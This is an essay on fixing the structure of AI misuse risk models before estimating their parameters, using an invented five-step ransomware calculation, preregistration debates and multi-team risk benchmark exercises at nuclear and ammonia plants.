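# Pre-specifying the structure of AI risk models before estimating their parameters

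## What a risk model's structure is and what fixing it in advance means

A risk model is a calculation that links a hazard to the likelihood and size of a harm. In AI risk models, the hazard is often an AI system's ability to do something, such as find weaknesses in software, and the harm is what people lose when somebody misuses that ability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. It draws on Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who described risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

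Modellers have a lot of latitude in how they do this. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls for risk modelling by "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define these methods and that the field has no consensus on what they are. A modeller who rearranges the steps after seeing the numbers can change the final figure a lot. Changing a risk model because of the answer it gives is tuning, and people can do it without realising it. Researchers in several sciences have responded to the same problem by fixing their choices before the results come in.

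### An invented cyber-attack model

Suppose that 100 attackers, helped by an AI system, each make 10 attempts a year to extort money from companies. An attempt has five steps: the attacker finds a vulnerable machine, breaks into it, gains administrator rights, spreads through the network and encrypts the files. Each step succeeds with probability 0.6, and each completed attack does $1 million of damage.

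If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one tells us nothing about success at the next, the calculation is short:

- Probability that an attempt succeeds: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078
- Attempts a year: 100 × 10 = 1,000
- Expected annual damage: 1,000 × 0.078 × $1 million ≈ $78 million

The $78 million is an average over many imagined years. Even if every input were correct and the attempts were independent, the number of successful attacks would vary by chance, falling between about 60 and 95 in 19 years out of 20. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the inputs are correct.

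The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the five step probabilities and the damage are the parameters. The structure is everything else that went into the calculation, including the decisions to have five steps and to multiply them. Jackson and colleagues use "architecture" for the structural choices that precede any parameter estimate. The example is much simpler than published work but has the same basic form. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine cyber risk models built for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Each model combines a number of actors, attempts per actor per year, a probability of success and damage per success.

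Decomposition means dividing an uncertain quantity into parts and estimating each part separately. The modeller could instead have asked someone to estimate the annual damage directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out SaferAI's six-step method, gives reasons for and against dividing further. A narrow question is easier to answer because the expert does not have to consider several factors at once, and a detailed risk model shows which step is the bottleneck. But a list of explicit steps will miss some routes that an expert's overall judgment would have covered. Experts who answer narrow questions may also each picture a different attack, in which case the product of their answers does not describe any of the attacks they pictured.

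Nobody has good records of how often each step of an attack fails, because attackers publish very little and what they do reveal mostly concerns attacks that worked. Modellers therefore get probabilities like the 0.6s through expert elicitation, a structured way of asking people who know the field for estimates. (This is different from "capability elicitation", which means getting an AI system to show what it can do.) The elicitation protocol specifies which experts the modellers ask, what they ask and show them, and how they combine the answers. In the Delphi method, a common choice, experts give estimates, learn what the others think, and then revise their own.

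### The structural choices

Even this toy calculation rests on six choices that no parameter estimate can settle.

The modeller first chose which scenarios to include, and the example has only one kind of attacker and one route to harm. The SaferAI methodology paper counts 560 possible combinations of actor, target and type of attack in the cyber domain, and the cyber report models nine of them. A total over a few scenarios omits any harm from the rest, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suspected that many current methods in effect give lower bounds.

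The structure also includes the outcome and the time span, here dollars of damage in one year. Murray and colleagues count dollars too in their cyber report, for simplicity, although they acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. The choice of outcome can make a risk model useless for a given decision. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, concerns risks that could contribute to events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No single attack in the invented model comes close to that scale, whatever the annual total is.

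Modellers also choose which steps to include. One could argue that the attacker must also steal data before encrypting it, and adding this as a sixth step with probability 0.6 would cut the expected damage from $78 million to $47 million. Another could argue that the attacker has two ways into the machine and needs only one of them. If each works with probability 0.6, independently of the other, at least one works with probability 0.84, and the expected damage rises to $109 million. Such choices come up often in practice. In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the team left out "defense evasion" as a separate step because the probabilities of other steps already reflected it. That was reasonable, but so would including it have been.

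Dependence between steps is easy to get wrong, because whether the multiplication is right depends on what question the experts thought they were answering. If each 0.6 is the probability of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, then 0.078 is correct however closely the steps are related. Partly for this reason, SaferAI's cyber team asked its experts for the probability that each step succeeds given that the preceding step has. If each expert instead considered a step in isolation, 0.078 is correct only if the steps are independent. But a skilled attacker who gets through the first step is probably better than average at the others. In the extreme case where the same attempts get through every step, the success probability is 0.6 and the expected damage is $600 million.

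Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one part of an attack tends to be good at others. They explain that modellers do it anyway because the number of possible pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Conditional questions only partly solve this problem. More people might attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to work, and Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that they do not currently measure that link.

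The last two choices are the rule for combining experts and the summary statistic. Suppose three experts are asked about the invented model, and one answers 0.4 for every step, another 0.6 and the third 0.8. The modeller could average the probabilities first, which gives 0.6 and the same $78 million as before. Or the modeller could calculate a total for each expert ($10 million, $78 million and $328 million) and average the totals, which gives $139 million. A modeller who keeps the three totals separate also has to choose which statistic to report. The mean is $139 million, the median is $78 million, and an upper percentile would be close to $328 million.

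The gap between mean and median also appears in a real risk model. When SaferAI's team ran human experts' estimates through its ransomware model, a few very high possible values pulled the mean of the total risk distribution above the 75th percentile.

### Preregistration

Preregistration started with clinical trials. Investigators enter a trial in a public registry before it begins and state what they will measure, so readers can compare the published result with the entry. The practice was much debated as it spread to other fields. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a paper about natural language processing, cites debates in epidemiology from 2012, social psychology from 2016 and experimental economics from 2019.

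Outside medicine, the main worry was what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the many decisions in an analysis that have more than one defensible option. According to *From Researcher Degrees of Freedom to Questionable Research Practices*, a guide for modellers in ecology and conservation, researchers facing such a decision tend to pick the option that gives the more favourable finding and sincerely believe it is the better one. A plan made beforehand rules out some of these options, or at least makes it visible when someone takes one.

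To preregister a study, a researcher enters the hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes the stamp as evidence that the decisions came before the study. The researcher can still explore the data in ways the plan did not include. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers label such work as exploratory and keep it separate from the claims they set out to test.

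Pre-specification means fixing choices before knowing the results that could influence them. It is broader than preregistration and needs no public record. One experiment in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies around a language model, falls between the two. The researchers call their plan a preregistration, but they froze it in a private repository with no independent time stamp, so an outsider cannot check when they wrote it. They did record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so anyone who obtains a copy of the plan can check that it is the same document. The researchers disclose that the timing cannot be checked and that they knew the results of two earlier studies at the time.

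The public record matters most to people outside the team, who would otherwise have only the team's word for the order of events. It cannot stop anybody from making decisions after seeing the data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) claims only that registration discourages this indirectly.

According to the ecology guide, many modellers reject preregistration as irrelevant to their work because the existing forms centre on testing a null hypothesis, which they don't do. The objection has some force for risk models too, because a form built around a hypothesis and a significance test has no place for the six choices above. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) also warns that a rigid plan is useless unless the researcher already knows exactly what the model is, and suggests registering the initial model, the summary statistics and the principles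 for choosing between models. Risk modellers, who seldom know the right model at the start, could register the same kinds of thing.

### What counts as a result when there is no dataset

In an experiment, "before the results" usually means before the data exist or before the researcher has looked at them. A risk modeller often has no such dataset. For the invented model, nobody has recorded the outcomes of a thousand attempts, and the experts produce the numbers as they answer. At least four kinds of information can play the role that data play in an experiment.

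Suppose the experts give the encryption step a probability of 0.9. The modeller may then decide that it was hardly an obstacle and remove it, which raises the total by 11%. Removing a step at 0.6 on similar grounds would raise it by two thirds. Decisions that depend on the estimates can be reasonable. To save their experts time, SaferAI's team did not ask how AI would change any probability that was already 85% or more without AI. Such a cutoff is harmless if the team picks it before seeing the estimates, but if the team can still move it after seeing which steps would drop out, it gives them another way to adjust the result.

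The running total is another, because a spreadsheet recalculates with every entry and the modeller usually has a provisional answer long before the work is finished. The estimate of one parameter can also depend on assumptions about another. For its ransomware model, SaferAI's team needed the number of attempts per actor per year in a world without AI. It had three candidate figures: 150 from an estimate of how much work a group of ten could handle, 350 from historical data, and 400 from the income such a group would need to stay motivated. The last two both assumed a success probability of about 10%, although the probability of success is a separate factor in the same model. The team settled on 200, giving more weight to the capacity estimate. The total is proportional to this number, so 400 would have given a baseline more than two and a half times as large as 150 would. The team deserves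 credit for letting readers see all this, but without a dated record, readers can't tell whether it chose the weighting before or after it had the three figures.

Earlier published estimates influence a model's structure less visibly. If another group has put the damage from the same kind of attack at $500 million, a modeller whose own total is $78 million will probably look for missing routes and hidden correlations. A modeller who gets $480 million will probably look no further, even though that model may have just as many faults.

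Finally, somebody will compare the total with a threshold. A modeller who knows that the threshold is $100 million knows which structural choices would move the estimate across it.

A team can arrange not to see the experts' judgments and the running total until the structure is final, for example by having one person collect the answers while others finish the model. It generally cannot avoid seeing published estimates or a threshold written into law. For those, the best it can do is state what it already knew when it fixed its choices, as *What Does a Harness Repair?* did about its earlier results. A description of a risk model as "fixed in advance" is therefore incomplete unless it says what the model was fixed in advance of.

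### Structure, protocol and threshold

A team can fix the structure, the elicitation protocol and the decision threshold separately, and fixing one does little to constrain the others.

If the modeller fixes only the structure, they can't change the five steps or the multiplication, but they can still invite a tenth expert whose views are well known, reword a question, or show the panel an alarming news story before the second round. Fixing only the protocol prevents this interference, but the modeller can still drop a step after the experts have answered. The rule for combining experts belongs to both the structure and the protocol, so it can easily be left out of both documents.

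Someone other than the modelers often sets the limit on tolerable risk. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. Aviation has long had such limits. The methodology paper cites the US rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even a perfectly registered risk model does not constrain decision-makers if they can choose the limit after seeing the estimate.

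Whoever sets a threshold also has to specify which statistic it applies to. Under a limit of $100 million a year, the three experts' version of the invented model passes if the regulator uses the median of $78 million but fails if it uses the mean of $139 million.

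## How late choices of structure can bias an estimate, and when timing does not matter

Changing the structure of the invented cyber-attack model changes the estimate even if every 0.6 stays the same. A modeller could decide that gaining administrator rights is part of breaking in, and that spreading through the network is part of encrypting the files. That leaves three steps, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and the expected annual damage is $216 million instead of $78 million. With five fully dependent steps, the expected damage is $600 million, as before. Under a limit of $100 million a year, the version with five independent steps passes and the other two fail, although the experts gave the same answers in all three.

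Merging steps, as in the three-step version, makes no difference to the estimate if the modeller does it before the elicitation and the experts adjust their answers perfectly. An expert asked about "breaking in and gaining administrator rights" as a single step would then answer 0.36 rather than 0.6. The experts can't make this adjustment if the modeller merges the steps afterwards, on the grounds that they already took administrator rights into account when they gave 0.6 for breaking in. SaferAI's team gave a reason of this kind for leaving out defense evasion. Unless someone recorded what each expert had in mind, nobody can show that such a reason is wrong.

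Full dependence is an extreme assumption, but much weaker dependence is enough to change the result. Suppose that half the attackers succeed at any step with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4. The average for each step, taken in isolation, is still 0.6. The probability of completing all five steps is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.4⁵, which is 0.169, so the expected damage is $169 million. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the model needs two skill levels, and whether it passes depends on that choice.

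### How much selection can shift a total

If a modeller calculates a total for each of several defensible structures and reports the lowest, the size of the bias depends on how widely the totals scatter. Risk estimates tend to differ by multiples, so orders of magnitude (factors of ten) are a convenient measure of scatter. Suppose the totals are normally distributed on this log10 scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two thirds of them within a factor of 3.2 of the median.

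The lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten lies 1.54 below it. So the reported total falls short of the average structure by:

- Lowest of five: 1.16 × 0.5 ≈ 0.58 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3.8
- Lowest of ten: 1.54 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5.9

If the typical defensible structure gives $300 million, a modeller who picks the lowest of five estimates will typically report about $79 million. A security vendor or campaigner who wants an alarming number and picks the highest of five will typically report about $1.1 billion.

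The result depends most on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 0.25, picking the lowest of five understates the risk by a factor of 2 rather than 3.8. The $78 million, $216 million and $600 million versions above have a standard deviation of 0.44, but they are invented and so are not evidence about real models. Measuring the real spread requires experiments in which several teams model the same risk. The calculation also assumes that the structures are independent draws, but structures devised by one modeller will share many steps. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the factor for five falls to about 2.6.

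Modellers are probably more likely to keep changing the structure until the total looks acceptable than to search for the lowest total. If the typical structure still gives $300 million and the limit is still $100 million, a structure chosen beforehand comes in under the limit 17% of the time. A modeller who tries up to five structures and stops at the first that passes gets a total under the limit 61% of the time, and one who tries up to ten does so 84% of the time.

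It takes even less searching than this to bias an estimate. A modeller might build one version and report it if it passes, but if it fails, reconsider one contested choice and report whatever results. If the revised version is another independent draw, the chance that the reported version passes rises from 17% to 31%. The modeller may have had a good reason for the change.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that most bias of this sort arises without anybody searching for a result. A researcher who is "fishing" runs many tests and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think a different case is far more common, in which the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. They write this as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data, φ stands for the choices made in the analysis, and T is the result. Preregistration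 fixes φ so that it no longer depends on y.

Gelman and Loken compare two studies of the menstrual cycle published in the same psychology journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility, defined as days 6 to 14, were three times as likely to wear red or pink as women on all other days. Durante and colleagues, who were studying political attitudes, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Gelman and Loken accept Beall and Tracy's statement that they were not fishing for a result. But if many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have followed the other convention and dropped those days, which would have seemed equally proper. A pattern in pink alone would also have fitted their theory. Researchers don't notice these alternatives because they see only one dataset.

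Claims about what people would have done with different data are hard to check, but *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post on a small trial of a preregistration protocol, offers some direct evidence. The researchers asked six participants what else they might have tried if their model had done worse than expected on the test data. Three described steps that would probably have compromised the result unless reported in full, such as readjusting the model's settings and rerunning the same test. Six people is a tiny sample, but they had just been through an exercise meant to prevent this.

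In a risk model, the experts' estimates take the place of y and the structure takes the place of φ. Gelman and Loken are mainly concerned with p-values, which measure how often a result at least as extreme would turn up if there were no real effect. Risk models seldom produce p-values, so that part of the argument does not apply, but a late choice of structure can still shift the reported total, as it did for the modeller who reconsidered once. Gelman and Loken also say that the problem would be minor in a field with large effects and precise measurements. AI risk modelling is far from being such a field, because most of its inputs come from expert judgment.

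Ecologists have the same difficulty with models that don't test hypotheses. In *A Framework for Questionable Research Practices in Ecological Modelling*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues searched the modelling literature for ways researchers make a model look more credible than it is, and sorted them into six classes: reporting results selectively, manipulating performance statistics, trying models until one looks good ("model fishing"), adjusting the data sample, inventing the hypothesis after seeing the result, and overstating what the model can do.

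Gould and colleagues illustrate two of the practices with an invented modeller who has to recommend one of two ways of managing a habitat. The first model predicts similar results for both. The modeller tries other models without any theoretical reason and keeps the one with the best performance score, but the predicted results are still similar. The modeller then changes the input values that represent the two actions until the preferred one has clearly better results, and publishes without mentioning any of this. Gould and colleagues call changing the inputs in this way "scenario hacking". An AI risk modeller could do much the same by changing which attackers and targets the model covers.

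Gould and colleagues count a decision that depends on data as questionable only if it is opportunistic, meaning that it serves an undisclosed wish for a particular result. They call a decision systematic if it follows a rule stated beforehand. A modeller who drops an input variable after finding that it is nearly identical to another has usually done the right thing. But the modeller who reconsidered once would have sincerely described the change as systematic, and without a record of the rule nobody could have contradicted that description. The catalogue does not estimate how often the problems it lists occur.

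### Whether a Bayesian should care about dates

A Bayesian starts with prior probabilities and updates them on the evidence. The date on which somebody wrote down the model is not part of the calculation. In the invented model, 0.6⁵ × 1,000 × $1 million comes to $78 million regardless of when the modeller settled on five steps. A reader who has the full model can ask whether attackers really need all five steps and whether success at one is related to success at another. The answers depend on facts about attackers, not on when the modeller chose the structure.

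Vandekerckhove, White and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Diversity in Cognitive Science*, apply the same principle to the narrower question of planning sample sizes. They say that data from a study with no planned sample size are as valid as any other, because after collection "all that matters are the data and the models". Yet they support preregistration, so they evidently don't think the principle makes it pointless.

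The objection is correct for a reader who can judge every structural choice on its merits. Few readers can, and they rarely see the models that the team discarded. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the risk except that a team has published a figure of $78 million. If the team fixed its structure in advance, the reader's best guess for the figure a typical defensible structure would give is $78 million. If the team instead tried five structures and picked the one with the lowest figure, and the scatter is as assumed above, the best guess is about $300 million. A Bayesian who doesn't know which of these happened has to assign a probability to each, and the date when the team fixed its structure is useful evidence for doing so.

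Registration only helps here if it covers everything the team tried. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* notes that many registered studies might never be published. If a team registered five risk models and published only the one with the lowest estimate, the time stamp would be genuine, but the estimate would still be biased by the full factor of 3.8. Readers would discover this only if somebody looked up the other four models.

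Bayesian modellers can also count the same evidence twice. *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a blog post that defends preregistration, describes a "double-update", in which the same data first suggest a model and then serve as evidence for it. Suppose a modeller gives a 20% probability to the idea that many attacks come through software suppliers. An incident report that is three times as likely if the idea is true should raise that probability to 43%. But if the report is what made the modeller take the idea seriously, so that it already feels 43% likely, entering the report as evidence raises the probability to 69%. A perfect reasoner could go back to the original 20%, but people remember their earlier beliefs badly once they know the outcome.

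Gelman and Loken consider a researcher who admits that different data would have led to a different analysis, but replies that a paper should report what was found. They have some sympathy with this, provided the researcher gives up the claim of statistical significance. But the conclusion then depends more on the prior. In an experiment that Bem published in 2011 as evidence of extrasensory perception, participants correctly guessed the future position of erotic pictures 53.1% of the time over 100 sessions. Under a prior that treats every true hit rate as equally likely, the probability that the true rate is above 50% is more than 99%. Gelman and Loken reject that prior because earlier attempts of this kind had mostly failed. A risk modeller who defends a late choice of structure on Bayesian grounds likewise has to say how plausible the structure was before the estimates arrived, and a dated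 record is better evidence of that than memory.

Another defence of preregistration, associated with the psychologist Daniël Lakens, rests on the severity of tests. A claim has passed a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. Suppose the claim is that annual damage is below $100 million, but the truth is $300 million and the estimates from defensible structures scatter around it as before. A structure fixed in advance wrongly supports the claim 17% of the time, while a modeller who can try up to five structures wrongly supports it 61% of the time. A pass is much weaker evidence in the second case, even if the structure that passed is the same. The weakness of this argument for risk models is that it assumes the truth lies in the middle of the defensible structures' estimates. All of them could be wrong in the same direction, and then even a severe test of this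 kind would mislead.

### Departures that need no correction

In *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, the economists Sarfati and Vilfort (2025) study how readers should interpret a result that was not in the registered plan when the researcher is honest and reports the planned results too. The usual confidence intervals assume that the researcher would have reported the estimate whatever its value. If the researcher would have reported it only when it was large, the reported values are too large on average. For example, if the true value is zero, the standard error is 1, and the estimate is reported only when it exceeds 1.96, the average reported value is 2.3.

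They propose that the researcher write down the "deviation set", which is all the data outcomes that would have led to the extra estimate. The researcher can then calculate an interval that accounts for the data having fallen in that set. The correction can be large when the data lie near the edge of the set, but is negligible when they lie well inside it.

Sarfati and Vilfort try this on a field trial by Bessone and colleagues (2021) of the economic effects of sleep among the urban poor. The team had registered daily net savings as their main savings measure. Many participants made large withdrawals just before the study ended, which pushed net savings down, so the team argued for using deposits instead. Sarfati and Vilfort drew three plausible deviation sets from the paper's text. The correction ranged from zero to economically meaningful, depending on the set.

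A departure from the plan needs no correction if the reason for it has nothing to do with the data, such as the publication of a better method or an oversight in the plan. It also needs no correction if the reason comes from data that are independent of the new estimate, such as a pilot study on a separate sample. A team building a risk model can therefore add a step because a standard list of attack techniques now includes it, or reword a question because it confused a pilot panel, without introducing this kind of bias.

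Correcting plain mistakes late avoids bias only if the team would have found them whatever the total was. A team that rechecks its spreadsheet only when the total exceeds $100 million will tend to fix errors that pushed the total up and miss those that pushed it down. Its published totals will be too low on average, even though every correction is right.

Risk modellers can't simply adopt the corrected intervals, because Sarfati and Vilfort's method requires estimates with roughly normal errors whose size the researcher can work out from the data. A panel of eight experts doesn't produce such estimates. But a risk modeller can still state what would have triggered a change, and a reader can then judge whether the trigger was related to the total.

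### Exploration, weak theory and wrong models

Some modellers think preregistration would make their models worse. MacEachern and Van Zandt (2019), in *Preregistration of Modeling Exercises May Not Be Useful*, describe model building as subjective and exploratory. They point out that modellers who apply a black-box method without exploring their data do as much damage as those who fit their models to noise. They expect that modellers who had to preregister would explore less, and less creatively. They would rather require researchers to publish their raw data and code.

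This argument has some merit, because experts' first answers may reveal that a question makes no sense, or that real attackers skip one of the steps. A team that felt bound by procedure to ignore such findings would publish a worse model. Releasing the data and code instead would usefully let readers test other structures, but it would not show how many structures the team tried or why it abandoned them.

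Vandekerckhove and colleagues reply with an example that MacEachern and Van Zandt had used themselves, a 2011 study that MacEachern co-wrote. Three analysts each received a small dataset, built a model, and gave a neutral third party a detailed description of their strategy and model. Each model was then tested on a larger dataset that had not been used to build it. The analysts could work however they liked until they handed over the description, and could change nothing afterwards, so freezing a model before its test does not require anybody to stop exploring.

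A risk modelling team can copy the first half of this by experimenting with a pilot panel, freezing the structure and then questioning the main panel. But it has no equivalent of the larger dataset. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI risk with flood risk, where modellers can check their predictions against flood records. Using a separate main panel stops the team from choosing a structure to get the total it wants, but it can't show that the structure is right.

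Blinding also leaves modellers free to choose a structure. *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes a 2017 project by Dutilh and colleagues in which the modeller received data with the key variable shuffled. The modeller could choose a suitable model but could not work towards a preferred result. In the invented five-step model, a colleague could multiply the total by a number kept secret until the structure was final, so that the modeller could not tell whether the true total was above or below the limit. Shuffling the experts' answers between the steps would not hide the total, because the product is the same in any order.

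*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* describes a compromise in which the modeller registers both an initial model and an "aspirational" one, with every detail that unlimited time, data and computing power would allow. For the invented model, the aspirational version might include several levels of skill and defenders who adapt. The modeller can then expand the initial model, but in a direction chosen before seeing the estimates.

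A more basic criticism, which Szollosi and colleagues made in their 2019 paper "Preregistration is redundant, at best", is that preregistration does nothing for bad theories. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) quotes them as arguing that the value of a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model reflects the underlying theory, and that there is little reason to expect registering a plan to lead to better theories. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* compares a theory that fits only toy problems to a multiplying machine that can handle 2 × 50 but fails at 86 × 27.

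This applies equally to risk models. If half the attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.8 and half with 0.4, the correct answer is $169 million, but even a perfectly preregistered model with five independent steps will give $78 million. *Why preregistration is not redundant* calls preregistration "harm reduction" in its subtitle, and we can use the assumptions of the selection calculation to estimate roughly how much harm it could remove. Suppose again that structures scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. A single structure chosen in advance is then typically off by a factor of 3.2, where "typically" refers to the root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and scatter. The lowest of five is typically off by 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.7. Fixing the structure in advance therefore removes the tendency to come out low but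 leaves most of the error. Whether real preregistration achieves even this much depends on how well people stick to it.

A poor structure may also be harder to drop once a team has committed to it. Jackson and colleagues say that structural choices are already difficult to revisit, and a public record gives the team another reason to defend them.

### Reporting many structures at once

On the same assumptions, averaging the totals from five independent structures on the log scale gives a typical error of 0.22 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.7, compared with a factor of 3.2 for a single structure chosen in advance. If every pair of structures has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is a factor of 2.4.

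Statisticians call one version of this idea multiverse analysis. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each contested choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. For the invented model, an analyst could consider three, five or six steps, one or two ways into the machine, and attackers who are all alike or of mixed skill (half with 0.8 at each step and half with 0.4). That makes twelve versions, with these expected annual damages in millions of dollars:

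| Steps | Alike, one way in | Alike, two ways in | Mixed skill, one way in | Mixed skill, two ways in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 302 | 288 | 358 |
| 5 | 78 | 109 | 169 | 205 |
| 6 | 47 | 65 | 133 | 161 |

Three of the twelve versions give figures under $100 million, and the median is about $165 million. The full table is more informative than any single entry because it shows that every version with mixed skill exceeds the limit, however many steps it has. Someone who wants to know whether the risk is tolerable should therefore find out how much attackers differ in skill before arguing about the number of steps.

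Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop largely favoured using several models, and suggest that ensembles, sets of models with somewhat different assumptions, may be the most defensible approach for AI risk. Similar results across the models increase confidence, while differences help identify the assumptions that matter most. Even models that give very different totals may rank the available safeguards in the same order, which could be all that a decision-maker needs. Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its past predictive performance and produces better-calibrated forecasts than the raw ensemble.

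Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. The weights in an AI risk ensemble would therefore have to come from judgment, and a team could adjust them after seeing the totals. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share a mistake. A dozen models that all assume independent parameters, as Jackson and colleagues say most current ones do, could give similar estimates that are all too low for the same reason.

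The choice of which structures to include can also bias the result. A second analyst might argue that the experts gave probabilities conditional on success at the earlier steps, so the numbers already account for mixed skill. The same analyst might find three steps too crude and add a version with seven. That leaves six versions with totals of $28 million, $39 million, $47 million, $65 million, $78 million and $109 million, and five of them pass. Both analysts have shown their readers a range of structures, and each can defend every inclusion and omission. More generally, if ten defensible structures scatter as before and a team averages the lowest five, the average understates the risk by a factor of about 2.3, while readers see five models in fair agreement.

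A team can avoid this by registering the options and the weights before it has any estimates, or by asking likely critics to nominate versions. The work involved limits how many versions it can include. Ten choices with two options each make 1,024 combinations, and the table above took little work only because every version reused the same 0.6. In a real project, a three-step version and a six-step version would need different questions, so the team has to decide on both before the experts meet. Versions that differ only in the dependence between steps, or in the rule for combining experts, need no new questions, so the team can add them at any time. They are therefore also the easiest to add or drop after seeing the totals.

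## Experiments in which several teams or experts model the same risk

The selection calculation assumed that totals from defensible model structures vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Since the 1980s, engineers have compared several teams' estimates of the same risk at nuclear and chemical plants, and other researchers have similarly compared teams' results from shared datasets. These experiments measure how much room modellers have to tune their results, but they do not show that anyone did so. Most participants had no obvious reason to prefer a high or a low answer.

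### The Ispra exercises

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised four benchmark exercises on realistic nuclear problems. They covered system reliability, common cause failures (where one cause disables several components at once), human reliability, and the sequences of events that lead to an accident (Poucet 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). In the common cause exercise, ten teams analysed the same auxiliary feedwater system at the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise (Poucet 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). They estimated how likely staff were to make errors in routine tests, and how likely operators were to diagnose a malfunction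 correctly and respond to it.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that in the systems reliability exercise, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of best estimates across the teams. If the teams had allowed properly for doubt about their own choices, their ranges should have been about as wide as that spread. An AI risk modeller who publishes an interval obtained by varying the parameters of a single structure will probably understate the uncertainty in the same way.

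One possible explanation is that people think through one model, or a few, and forget that they could have used another. *Preregistration for TAO-RRT Project* (2024) describes a planned test of this idea with 600 online participants, who will predict future sales from a scatterplot and state how uncertain they are. The researchers will sometimes show participants the true trend line and sometimes leave them to guess it. They predict that participants will allow for the noise around the line but not enough for uncertainty about where the line goes. The document contains only the plan and predictions, so it is not yet evidence for the theory.

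### One ammonia plant, seven teams

The ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, gives more detail on where the differences come from. Seven European teams analysed one ammonia storage site, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents and the same answers to their questions.

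The teams first listed what could go wrong. Their methods varied and their lists differed a lot in detail, but every team identified the most important hazards. The coordinators then gave them a common list of accidents, and six teams estimated how often each one would happen. The seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require. For the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, the estimates ranged from one failure in 270 years to one in almost 7 million years.

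The coordinators looked into the differences and found that the teams had often made different assumptions about what they were modelling. For one 10-inch pipe, one team considered a length of 10 metres and two others considered 900 metres. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. The coordinators therefore fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated their estimates. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, calculated from the frequencies that Lauridsen and colleagues published for the two rounds.

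| Accident | Each team's own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch discharge pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 20-inch pipe from refrigerated tank breaks | 100 | 15 |
| 4-inch pipe to users breaks | 12 | 19 |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| 4-inch pipe from pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
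| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Ship unloading arm fails | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Truck unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |

The median factor fell from about 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck arm, but three other accidents in the table still have factors of about 250 or more. The spread for the truck's tank widened greatly because one team's estimate rose more than six-hundredfold between the rounds. For the accident with the median factor of 44, the six estimates have a standard deviation of 0.57 orders of magnitude, close to the 0.5 assumed in the selection calculation. This weakly supports that assumption, since the estimates are for one accident rather than a total and the teams also used different failure data.

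Some of the first round's disagreement is weak evidence about risk analysis in general. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute part of it to ambiguous descriptions of the accidents and to the teams' limited contact with plant staff, who could have answered factual questions such as how long a pipe was. AI risk modellers can settle fewer questions by asking someone, because nobody can look up, for example, how many attackers will use a future AI system.

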